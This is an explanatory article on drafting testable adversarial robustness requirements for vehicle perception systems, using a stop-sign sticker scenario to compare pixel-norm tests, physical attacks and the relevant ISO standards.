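# Writing verifiable adversarial robustness requirements for automotive perception

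## What a testable robustness requirement for vehicle perception contains

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the road and what is on it. Neural networks do much of this work, and people can deliberately mislead them, sometimes with just stickers on a traffic sign. An adversarial robustness requirement specifies how the vehicle must behave when someone tries to mislead them. A carmaker might put one in a supplier's contract, and a test laboratory might later have to judge whether the supplier has met it. The requirement must therefore be worded so that two people who disagree about the product would still reach the same verdict.

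A simple case is a car approaching a stop sign at 48.29 km/h (30 mph). Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used this case to assess perception at NIST, the US standards institute, in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. The other figures here are illustrative. The sign is 0.75 m wide, and the camera takes 30 frames per second with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The sign's width in the image is 2,000 times its real width divided by its distance, which gives 15 pixels at 100 m, 30 at 50 m and 60 at 25 m. The car moves about 45 cm between frames, so the camera takes roughly 56 pictures of the sign as the distance shrinks from 50 m to 25 m. The attacker may stick printed material on the sign but do nothing else.

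Suppose the specification for this car reads "the system shall be robust to adversarial attack". One tester covers the whole sign with a printed black sheet, the car drives through, and the tester records a failure. Another prints a sticker design from an old paper, made for a different network, the car stops, and the tester records a pass. Both followed the specification. NASA's checklist for engineers, *How to Write a Good Requirement*, lists "robust" as an unverifiable term, along with "safe" and "adequate". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) similarly argues that, in research on defences, a claim of robustness without a stated attacker is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. The black sheet is a trivial falsification. The claim becomes impossible to falsify when the supplier can dismiss every successful attack as one the requirement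 was never meant to cover.

### From the sign to the brakes

The car uses several pieces of software to recognize the sign and brake for it. A detector, usually a neural network, locates the objects in each camera image and gives each a class and a confidence score. A tracker links detections from one frame to the next, so the car does not lose track of a sign that the detector misses once. Sensor fusion combines the camera data with lidar and radar data. A planner picks a path and a speed, in this case a stop at the line, and a controller turns the plan into braking. Designs differ in the order of these steps and in how many of them use neural networks. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area*, an overview from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, describes systems in which a neural network's output controls the steering and brakes directly, and others in which conventional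 software processes that output first.

A physical attack enters before all this, in the scene in front of the sensors. The attacker changes the sign, and what reaches the detector then depends on distance, angle, light and the camera itself. A perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that a robustness test allows, is therefore a poor way to describe a sticker's effect. A missed detection matters only if it makes the car misbehave, and researchers have mostly not checked whether it does. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks and defences for autonomous driving, found that about a quarter of the evaluations covered the behaviour of the whole driving system. For camera object detection, the share was 7.4%.

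Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks on stop-sign detection make a car run the sign. They printed attacked signs from earlier work at full size, filmed them on a real road from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance band. They then fed those detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The most effective attack made the detector miss the sign in 71.2% of frames (its frame-level success rate). Yet the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. With one of the detectors, the car stopped because the attack caused most of its misses at longer distances. Between 15 and 20 m, that detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had the sign before the car reached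 the roughly 15 m it needed to brake from 30 mph.

Trackers do not necessarily make cars safe from stickers. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking and tracking, they raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that fusion and planning can also amplify perception errors. Their argument is based on how the parts connect, while Wang and colleagues have measurements, but both point to the need to test the whole chain. For some future designs, this will be the only option. The final stage of the plan in *autonomous driving stack architecture*, from the open-source driving project Autoware, is a single network with no separate perception module, so testers would have no detector output to inspect.

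### Kinds of attack and attacker

Patches and stickers are printed patterns that an attacker fixes to a sign, a vehicle or clothing. Projected light can have a similar effect without leaving anything behind. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) shows a related method, an infrared display on the sign, which it describes as stealthy to humans. Camouflage covers a larger object, such as a car, with a pattern that misleads detectors; Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a test of this kind with a scale model and a driving simulator. Altered road markings target lane detection, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) recounts a study in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane within a driver's reaction time. False lidar or radar returns are signals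 that an attacker sends into the sensor so that it registers, for example, an obstacle that is not there.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately made to cause an error in a neural network. NIST's definition (2025) also requires the input to resemble the original, while Carlini and colleagues treat resemblance as one possible limit on the attacker. The looser definition suits road signs because a sticker can be clearly visible and still attract no attention. The detector can miss a sign or misclassify it, as in BSI's illustration of a network that classifies a stop sign as a 100 km/h speed limit.

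Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the network completely, including its internal parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs, or develops the attack on a similar network and hopes it carries over. Two-thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed assumed white-box knowledge. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption even when a supplier keeps the network secret, because a designer cannot reasonably count on keeping a defence secret, and because a system that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, though the reverse does not hold.

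An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Suppose the supplier adds a filter that recognises published sticker patterns. A tester who uses only those patterns will report an excellent result, but an attacker who knows about the filter will use a different pattern. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that a study that tests one fixed attack on one fixed defence cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence. Shen and colleagues reviewed eight papers on defences for driving systems and found that only three included any test against adaptive attacks.

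### The parts of the requirement

A tester needs to know the attacker, the operating conditions, the behaviour the car must preserve, the measure and its threshold, the test method and its search effort, and the software version the result applies to.

Carlini and colleagues call for a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A success rate means little without these, and *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing rates from tests based on different assumptions about the attacker. Limits on the attacker also settle disputes, because an attack that exceeds them does not disprove the claim. This protects the supplier from the black sheet, but it also gives the supplier a reason to define as weak an attacker as possible, so the customer has to ask for a justification of the limits as well as a result within them.

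The operating conditions come from the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the driving system is meant to work. Vassilev and colleagues ran 972 simulated approaches to a stop sign with different cloud, rain, fog and sun positions and four levels of obstruction. Poor light from fog or a low sun harmed detection most, and combining bad weather with an obstructed or altered sign made detection worse. Passing a test at noon in clear weather is therefore weak evidence that a system would pass on a foggy evening. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed practitioners, who often already worked from scenarios and operational design domains because they found it hard to specify perception up front.

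The behaviour is probably the hardest part to state. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) points out that robustness to small input changes has a precise mathematical form, whereas "detect everything that matters for driving" has none. One way round this is to compare the network's accuracy with and without a change to the image. For instance, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, require that a network's accuracy at recognising cars does not fall when frost appears in the image, as long as the visual change stays at or below 0.84 on a scale that starts at zero. They derived the limit from experiments with human participants. A computer can check such a requirement automatically, but the requirement does not specify an attacker or a vehicle.

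For a stop sign, the simplest behaviour to require is that the car stops. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects to this whole scenario because a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs and with ordinary signs that its detector misses, so a slightly more robust sign classifier may be worth little. The objection is stronger against a requirement on the classifier alone than against one on the car, which could meet the requirement by using a map or watching cross traffic. A car with a map still needs to see signs, since Vassilev and colleagues note that temporary stop signs appear at roadworks and near school buses before any map includes them.

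The requirement must define the measure as carefully as the behaviour. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), an early and much-cited sticker study, reports 84.8% success for one design on video from a moving vehicle. That figure is the share of sampled frames, cropped to the sign, in which a classifier gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen, and no car had to make a decision. The 71.2% in Wang and colleagues' experiment needs even more caution. It averages over all distances up to 45 m, and their own detection rates imply that, averaged the same way, the same detector would have missed a *clean* sign in about 66% of frames, so the sticker added about five percentage points. A frame-level measure therefore needs a baseline from the unaltered sign. A vehicle-level measure needs enough runs, because a car that ran the sign one time in four would still complete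 ten test runs without a violation about 6% of the time.

A threshold also means little unless the requirement fixes the search effort, for example the number of designs the tester tries and the number of queries to the network. Carlini and colleagues consider existing attacks with default settings insufficient, because their designers tuned them to other defences. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, one set of attacked signs, supplied by the people who had designed them, had a success rate of only 5.2% against a detector of the intended type. Wang and colleagues suspect that their copy of the detector had different trained parameters. As a robustness test result, 5.2% would make the detector look excellent, though nobody had searched for an attack on that particular copy. The requirement should also specify the software version, because new parameters can change the result while the network's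 name and structure stay the same.

### A draft for the stop sign

The requirement will accompany documents that follow three road-vehicle standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the function as designed is inadequate in some situation. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering over a vehicle's life. Newer documents cover neural-network robustness (ISO/IEC 24029) and AI in road vehicles (ISO/PAS 8800).

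NASA's checklist asks for one thought per requirement, in a positive form, and for a description of what the product must do and not how. "The detector shall use adversarial training" would fail on the last count, since it prescribes a method of building the network. A draft that follows the checklist could read:

> Under operating conditions C, the vehicle shall stop before the stop line in at least P per cent of approaches to a stop sign that an attacker of profile A has altered.

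The tester verifies it by search method S on software version V. The letters stand for the following entries:

| Part | Already fixed | Still blank |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker (A) | Printed material on the sign, nothing else | Largest area; knowledge of the network and its defences; time to prepare |
| Operating conditions (C) | 48.29 km/h; sign 0.75 m wide | Road surface, light, weather, lane position |
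| Behaviour | A stop before the line | Whether a driver takeover or a safe stop elsewhere also counts |
| Measure and threshold (P) | Share of approaches with a correct stop | The percentage; the number of approaches; the distance by which perception must report the sign |
| Test method (S) | Attacks designed against this vehicle | Number of designs and queries; how much of the search may run in simulation |
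| Version (V) | Camera with 30 frames per second and a 2,000-pixel focal length | Software identifier; changes that call for a new test |

NASA advises against leaving many values "to be determined". It prefers a best estimate marked "to be resolved", along with the reasoning behind it, the work needed to settle it, a responsible person and a deadline. For the sticker's area, the requirement would therefore give a provisional figure and name the person responsible for it.

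## Why a limit on pixel changes does not describe a physical attack

The evidence of robustness that a supplier offers often comes from a test that involves no stickers. Most research on adversarial examples limits how much an attacker may change an image's pixel values, regardless of what happens in the scene in front of the camera. Because the method is precise and easy to run, people writing requirements may be tempted to copy its limit.

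### The standard test

To a network, an image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel. Call the original image x and an altered copy x′. The tester looks for an x′ that makes the network's output wrong and satisfies

> ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change as a single number, and ε is the perturbation budget. Three norms are common. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or straight-line distance. L0 is the number of values that changed by any amount. A typical L∞ budget is 4/255 or 8/255, meaning four or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, a change people can barely see.

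Nobody can try every x′ inside the limit, so testers search. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which a German audit has also used. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the step as

> x′(next) = Proj[ x′ + α · sign(∇J) ]

J is the network's loss, a number that grows as the output gets more wrong. Its gradient ∇J shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. PGD moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection (Proj) then moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit, and the two steps repeat. For an L2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer. At an L∞ budget of 8/255 on common research datasets, Carlini and colleagues expect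 the search to settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, and they recommend at least ten random starting points.

A failed search does not prove that no harmful x′ exists. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Gilmer and colleagues, counts 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. In a test on stop signs, Chen and colleagues attacked a detector with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that tunes its own step size. The detector scored 95.1% on their accuracy measure under this attack, but only 70.5% under plain random noise. A search for the worst case should do at least as much harm as random noise, so this one probably got stuck or had a smaller budget, and the 95.1% alone would have made the detector look robust.

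### A sticker and a shadow in numbers

At 25 m, the stop sign in the running example fills a crop of 60 by 60 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1, so the crop has 10,800 values. The table compares a typical research perturbation with a sticker that changes a tenth of the pixels by 0.8 and a harmless shadow that lowers every value by 0.25.

| Change to the crop | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
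|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 on every value | 10,800 | 3.3 | 0.03 |
| Sticker: 0.8 on a tenth of the pixels | 1,080 | 26.3 | 0.8 |
| Shadow: 0.25 on every value | 10,800 | 26.0 | 0.25 |

Each L2 figure is the change per value times the square root of the number of values changed, so the sticker's is 0.8 × √1,080, or about 26.3. A budget of 8/255 is far too small to allow the sticker. Any budget large enough to allow it, which means at least 26.3 in L2 or 0.8 in L∞, also allows the shadow.

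A budget that covers the sticker admits more than the shadow, which the car should cope with anyway, since it should recognise a shaded sign. It also allows the tester to erase the sign, or nearly so, and a supplier would be right to refuse it. Carlini and colleagues point out that an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets a tester turn any image solid grey, so no network can do better than guess, and the sticker needs 0.8. In L2, the distance from the crop to flat grey is 103.9 (the square root of 10,800) times the standard deviation of the crop's values, so a budget of 26.3 is enough to erase any crop with a standard deviation up to 0.25.

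An L0 limit of 1,080 values does admit the sticker and exclude the shadow. But the same sticker changes about 270 values at 50 m and about 70 at 100 m, so the limit would have to change with every frame. L0 also allows 360 separate dots scattered over the crop, including on the background, where the attacker in the example may not put anything. Correcting both problems means specifying a connected area on the sign, which is a limit on the sticker itself.

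Small budgets also exclude many image changes that occur in ordinary driving. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting an image by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one in any of these norms. At 25 m, the unaltered sign grows by about a pixel from one frame to the next. Even photos from a stationary camera differ by more than the budget. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds with three cameras, including a dashboard camera. The largest pixel change between consecutive photos averaged about 75 brightness steps out of 255 and was never below 33. These L∞ figures exaggerate the noise because a single flickering pixel can determine them, but on average 78% of the pixels changed.

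### One pattern for the whole approach

PGD computes a new change for each image and can alter every pixel. The person with the sticker has one pattern, which must work in dozens of frames as the car approaches. According to *AdvScene* (2026), the pattern must still work after printing and camera capture, and despite changes in viewpoint, distance, light and sensor noise. Attack designers usually handle this with expectation over transformation, which optimises the pattern for its average effect over many simulated rotations, sizes and brightness levels. The PGD attacker is stronger than the person with the sticker because it can tailor its change to each image, but much weaker because ε limits the size of that change. A single ε cannot correct for both differences.

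Patches designed on a computer often lose much of their effect when printed. Biton and colleagues tested two attack methods on two detectors and five kinds of object, including a stop sign. Average detection confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.66 when they pasted the patches into the images, but only to 0.90 when they printed them. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that printed patches worn by people failed under most of the shifts and rotations in its hardest tests. A supplier could not safely count this loss as a safety margin, because Biton and colleagues then designed patterns in the scene itself, using a projector and a camera, and under specific conditions the loss disappeared.

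Pixel changes do not apply to lidar, because a lidar scan is a set of points in space. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes typical lidar attacks as adding a few false points while leaving most of the real object's shape intact. An added point has no earlier value to measure a change from, and the same is true of a false radar return.

### Which rules would an attacker follow?

Gilmer and colleagues made the broader case against norm limits in 2018. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, under which the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and may alter it only within a norm limit. They then classified attacks by the restriction on the attacker, who may have to make a change that nobody can detect, only preserve the content of an image, avoid looking suspicious, or deliver some required content, or may face no restriction at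 all. They found convincing real examples of every kind except the undetectable change, which is closest to the standard rules.

Someone attacking a stop sign does not have to start from a particular photograph of it or make the attack invisible. They can put a bag over the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attacker who changes nothing and waits for an image that the network gets wrong anyway. A defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes this attack easier, even if it improves measured robustness to small pixel changes.

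The running example rules out the bag and the fallen sign because it limits the attacker to printed material. But a pixel-change limit ε large enough to allow the sticker could also allow a plain grey bag.

One defence of norm limits is that they stand in for "looks the same to a person". Earlier work had already shown that two images can look alike and still be far apart in a norm. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, showed that two images can also be close in a norm and look different. In their online studies with two standard image sets, participants often took the original and the altered image for different objects or digits, even though the changes were smaller than the limits researchers commonly allowed. Closeness in a norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for looking alike. The images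 were tiny, so the result is little guide to how visible a given ε would be on a camera frame, but it does show that a small change in a norm cannot be assumed to go unnoticed.

Later work has mostly refined this criticism. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) show an image that keeps its true label under noise, blur and stronger colours, but gets a different one under another change of the same L∞ size. They propose measuring direction as well as size. For each image, their method finds the directions that lead towards training images of other classes, measures how far a change moves along each of them, and divides that by the distance at which the true label would change. The largest result is the threat score. The shadow would probably score low, as it should. The sticker might also score low, because any driver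 would still see a stop sign. The score also does not account for what a person could print or where they could put it.

### Does norm robustness carry over to stickers?

This mismatch matters partly because networks that resist small pixel changes do not necessarily resist stickers. The main way to make a network resist small pixel changes is adversarial training, which means training it on attacked images, usually generated by PGD within an L∞ budget.

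In an early study, *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) used simulated stickers on 40 images of stop signs to attack classifiers with and without training against norm-limited attacks. Most of the trained classifiers did at best slightly better than the original, and the best stayed under 50% accuracy against the stronger sticker attacks. The same classifiers held up much better against norm-limited attacks, so the training worked for the attacks it covered but carried over poorly to stickers.

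The most detailed recent comparison, *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), has mixed results. It tested three person detectors against a patch and two kinds of patterned clothing, and each attack used full knowledge of the defended network. The table gives average precision before and after L∞ training. This score, out of 100, falls with both missed people and false detections.

| Detector | Patch | Clothing, repeated texture | Clothing, camouflage style |
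|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 → 56.1 | 0.2 → 30.5 | 0.3 → 39.6 |
| FCOS | 53.9 → 29.9 | 0.0 → 30.1 | 0.1 → 17.7 |
| DN-DETR | 2.4 → 23.5 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 2.8 → 0.1 |

L∞ training made Faster R-CNN more robust to every attack. It made FCOS much worse against the patch and much better against the clothing, and it had the opposite effect on DN-DETR. The results also depend on the training method. Faster R-CNN scored 30.5 against the repeated texture with the L∞ method in the table, but only 1.4 with a different L∞ method. A buyer who chose between the two versions of FCOS by their scores against norm-bounded attacks would presumably have picked the L∞-trained one, which did 24 points worse against the patch.

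Chen and colleagues report a small result for stop signs. A detector retrained on Auto-PGD images scored 85.6% on images with simulated stickers, compared with 89.0% for the original detector. They seem to have tested both detectors on the same attacked images. If so, the retrained detector was never tested on stickers designed to fool it, and it could score lower on those.

*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, though for cameras that look down on traffic from above. It argues that training on pixel changes mainly teaches a network to ignore irrelevant features, such as background patterns, whereas a patch on the object interferes with the features the network needs. This explanation fits the failures better than the successes on Faster R-CNN. Li and colleagues found that small L∞ changes can still help, since adding them to training on square patches raised the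 score against the patch from 35.4 to 72.8.

These are all digital tests. For printed or worn patterns, Li and colleagues tested only an undefended detector and one with their own combined training, on four videos. They argue that digital tests suffice because physical attacks are usually weaker. That is often true, but *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences on 540 photographs of printed patches and found that one that had done well digitally fell behind many others, because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. So there is little evidence that norm robustness helps against a real sticker on a real sign, and the digital tests already show that norm robustness can be a misleading indicator.

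### What norm tests are good for

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm robustness does not imply robustness to realistic attackers, but they think a model that lacks the first almost certainly lacks the second. The FCOS results partly support this. The detector without L∞ training collapsed against both kinds of clothing, but it did better than the L∞-trained version against the patch. A bad norm score is therefore a reason to investigate further, but a tester cannot use it to predict which attack will succeed.

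Norm tests are easier to justify as research. The lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls them a toy game that is interesting because it is clear and difficult, but irrelevant to most practical purposes. *Position* (2025), a paper mainly about language models, describes the game as still largely unsolved.

Norm limits also allow proofs, because they define the permitted changes exactly. A proof can establish that no change within ε alters the network's answer on a given image, which searching for such a change cannot do. Carlini and colleagues stress that the proof covers only the images that were checked. Proofs are also possible without a norm. *CertMask* (2025) certifies image classifiers against square patches with any content in any position, as long as the patch covers no more than 1, 2 or 3% of the image. Such a patch is much closer to a sticker, but the sticker in the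 example covers 10% of its crop, and a vehicle's detector has to locate signs as well as classify them.

For a carmaker, a PGD test is probably most useful as a regression test. It needs no test track, printer or good weather, and engineers can repeat it on every new software version if they fix the images, budget, step size, number of steps and random starts. If accuracy at a budget of 8/255 on the same thousand sign images drops from 60% to 45% after an update, someone should find the cause before the update ships, even though the drop doesn't show whether the car will now run a stop sign. The supplier can keep the test among its release checks, but the requirement's description of the attacker still needs limits on the sticker, starting with its area.

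## What existing standards and audit catalogues offer

Published documents can supply part of a robustness requirement. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI safety in road vehicles. The German project AIMobilityAuditPrep wrote a catalogue of audit requirements and tried some of them on a traffic-sign classifier. These documents contain useful definitions and a procedure for setting thresholds, but very little on deliberate physical attacks, such as someone placing a sticker to mislead the perception system.

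### Formal proof in ISO/IEC 24029

Part 1 of the series (2021) surveys methods for assessing robustness and can help a tester choose one. It is a technical report, a type of ISO document that gives information but sets no requirements, so there is nothing in it for a supplier to comply with or breach.

Part 2 of ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets a requirement. The user describes the network exactly as a mathematical function and writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and a software tool looks for a proof. ISO's example is a network that labels an image "car". For a given network and image, there is a yes-or-no answer to whether changing the value of any one pixel would change the label.

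A formal verification tool can end with a proof, a counterexample or no result. A contract has to cover inconclusive runs, because they are neither a pass nor a fail. They will probably occur, since perception networks are large and ISO acknowledges that formal methods can have trouble with scale.

Before proving anything, the user has to define the domain, meaning the set of inputs the network must handle. ISO requires a domain to be based on clearly defined attributes and recommends that these have limits. One of its examples is a face detector whose domain covers faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. The stop sign's domain can be written the same way. "The sign is at least 15 pixels wide and at least 90% visible" lets a tester decide whether an image is in the domain. It also translates the operational design domain, which describes roads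 and weather, into properties of an image.

ISO then defines four properties that a user can try to prove. The stop-sign versions in the table are illustrations.

| Property | What it describes | Possible version for the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when the input changes | The detector still reports a stop sign when a sticker covers 5% of it |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies when the input changes | The estimated distance to the sign changes by at most 2 m |
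| Relevance | How the inputs rank by their influence on the output | Pixels on the sign matter more than pixels in the background |
| Reachability | Whether the system can get into a given set of states | The car never passes the line without having stopped |

A stability property can be closed ("is the variation under this threshold?") or open ("what is the largest stable domain?"). Only the closed form gives a pass or a fail, though the open form can help an engineer find a realistic threshold. The draft stop-sign requirement, that the vehicle shall stop before the line, is closest to a reachability property of the whole car, but suppliers can most easily offer a stability proof for the network alone as evidence.

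Such a proof is usually local, meaning it covers only one test image and a defined set of changes to it. In ISO's example, an image that the network correctly labels as a car keeps that label under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. The car in the running example takes about 56 pictures of the sign between 50 m and 25 m, so covering them all would take about 56 proofs, which would still apply to only one approach in one kind of light.

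A global property holds for every valid input, so the user must be able to define which inputs are valid. ISO considers this feasible where each input has a meaning of its own, as in aircraft collision avoidance. A single pixel value has no such meaning, and nobody knows how to write limits on pixel values that admit every picture of a stop sign and nothing else. Proofs about camera images are therefore likely to stay local for now.

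Part 2 does not exclude attacks, since ISO describes robustness as covering conditions that change "naturally or adversarially". But the user has to write the attacker's options as a mathematical statement. This is possible for a patch of limited size with any content, as the CertMask certificates for image classifiers show. It is much harder for a sticker that the camera sees as distance, angle and light change.

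### Thresholds in the draft of Part 3

ISO's draft of Part 3 of *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, dated 8 December 2025, covers statistical methods, which test a sample of inputs and draw conclusions from the results. Voting had closed by ISO's stage date of 28 April 2026, and ISO still lists the draft as under development. It carries a warning that it may change and must not be called an International Standard. A contract should therefore copy the clauses it needs, or cite the draft by its date, and avoid the phrase "in accordance with ISO/IEC 24029-3".

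The most useful part of the document is the order of work. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. At the start of a project, the developer shall specify the robustness objectives and how to measure them, set thresholds, and justify those thresholds in writing. The developer should also describe the type, variability and intensity of each perturbation (any disturbance of the input, such as rain). During verification, the tester shall measure the effect of each perturbation separately where possible, and then of meaningful combinations. Each part of the domain has its own threshold, so good results in daylight cannot make up for bad ones in fog.

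However, a developer who sets no threshold at the beginning may set one during development, after considering the network's baseline performance. This loophole would let a supplier measure what the network achieves, set the threshold just below that, and still have fixed it before the official assessment. A customer can prevent this by writing the threshold into the contract before the supplier has any results.

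The draft has three measures with a pass threshold:

- **Performance drop.** The tester measures performance under expected and unexpected conditions and subtracts one from the other. The network passes if the drop is below the threshold.
- **Failure rate.** The tester applies a defined disturbance to many inputs and counts the cases in which the network does not respond as specified.
- **Violation probability.** The tester estimates the probability that the network breaks the property at all, and compares it with a critical probability set beforehand. Because such failures can be very rare, the draft refers to methods that narrow the search towards them in stages.

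These measures can give different results on the same data. Suppose a tester has 100 pairs of photographs, each showing a stop sign with and without a sticker. The detector finds 96 of the clean signs and 90 of the altered ones, a drop of six points. With the sticker, it missed eight signs it had found without the sticker, and found two it had missed. If the requirement is stability, its failure rate is 10%, because its output changed in ten pairs. With a limit of 8%, this detector passes on performance drop but fails on failure rate.

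Another weakness of performance drop is that it is zero for a detector that never finds a stop sign. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, one detector missed the clean sign almost as often as the attacked sign, so it would have passed a requirement that allowed a drop of ten points. A requirement that uses this measure should also set a minimum score for the attacked sign.

The violation probability depends on how the tester samples the disturbances, whereas an attacker chooses stickers deliberately. The draft also describes two measures that cannot serve as pass criteria. One estimates the smallest change that would alter the network's decision, and the other measures how complicated the shape of its outputs is. ISO recommends using both to compare networks, not to assess them in absolute terms. A supplier's report containing only these figures can show the customer which of two networks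 is probably more robust, but not whether either is robust enough.

The advice on test data includes a type of dataset that suits the stop sign well, made up of pairs that should differ only in the factor under test. A tester could film each approach twice in the same light and from the same lane position, once with the clean sign and once with the sticker. This would provide the baseline that a frame-level measure needs. Two real approaches never match exactly. Adding the sticker to the images digitally gives more closely matched pairs, but it loses the effects of printing and of the camera.

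ISO is more cautious about reachability, where the test inputs form a sequence and each output of the network affects its next input. For example, a late detection changes the car's speed and so the next image. Sampling can miss sequences that lead to the bad state, and ISO notes that the probability of this is hard to estimate. The draft recommends statistical methods for this property only when the range of possible outputs is small enough and the tester runs enough sequences, but it gives no number for either.

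### Attacks in the same draft

The draft defines adversarial robustness as the ability to keep giving correct outputs despite slight input perturbations designed to cause errors. It mentions adversarial testing as one example of measuring a performance drop. In its two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness, the tester fixes a maximum perturbation, attacks the inputs within it and reports how often the network misclassifies them. The draft suggests methods such as PGD or the single-step fast gradient sign method.

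This is the norm-limited test from the previous section, but the clause does not specify the norm, the size of the limit, the number of steps or random starts, or what the attacker knows. Suppliers could therefore comply with anything from a single step and a tiny limit to a thousand steps and a large one. In IT security, the Common Criteria evaluation scheme at least grades the effort an attack takes. The clause also refers only to misclassification, so users have to decide how to count a sign the detector misses entirely.

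In fairness to ISO, the draft has to serve for speech, text and medical data as well as for road signs, and it could hardly specify a sticker. Its general procedure is more useful here than its clause on attacks. A requirement writer can treat the sticker itself as the perturbation and describe it as the draft recommends:

- type: printed material on the face of the sign
- variability: any design, in any position
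- intensity: up to a stated area

The rules about fixing and justifying thresholds then apply to the sticker as they would to rain. Testers still need to search for the worst design, since results from a random sample of stickers would be weak evidence of how the system handles a skilled attacker.

The draft also allows a system to achieve robustness by detecting that something is wrong and handing control to an operator, which in a car could be the driver. The assessment then measures how well the system detects problems. But the draft bases this assessment on inputs that lie completely outside the data the system was meant for, while it classes adversarial robustness as a matter of inputs inside the intended domain. A detector of unusual inputs might not react to a small sticker on an otherwise ordinary sign, so a supplier who relies on handover would have to show separately that the system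 detects attacks.

### ISO/PAS 8800

The series on neural networks is not specific to vehicles. ISO covers AI in vehicles in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) with less agreement than a full standard needs. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts two standards to systems that use AI: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that are inadequate as designed.

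Its scope is unwanted vehicle behaviour that results from hardware faults, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies" of the AI. A detector that misses an altered stop sign would presumably have an output insufficiency, whatever the cause. But neither the scope nor any heading in the table of contents mentions deliberate attacks. The more detailed contents list in ISO's draft of August 2024 has entries for robust learning, data unlike the training data and changes in the data over time, but none for attacks. Training methods for robustness could well apply to attacks too, though none of these headings suggests a test that a supplier would have to pass.

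In the specification's introduction, ISO explains that it considers detailed requirements for the process or the product impossible because AI has so many applications in vehicles and the technology changes so quickly. Instead, the manufacturer must build an assurance argument for each project, which is a structured case, with evidence, that the AI elements are safe. The specification gives guidance on deriving requirements, designing metrics and thresholds, and virtual and physical testing, but the manufacturer must supply the content. For more on properties such as robustness, ISO refers readers to other documents, including the survey, Part 1 of the 24029 series.

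The guidance on deriving requirements is useful for tracing where one comes from. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should start from these inputs:

- what the function has to do, and the safety requirements already assigned to the AI system
- a definition of the input space
- the safety properties expected of the AI, and a safety analysis of the system
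- weaknesses found during operation

A successful sticker attack on an earlier model would fit the last of these, and the developer could cite it as the reason for the new requirement.

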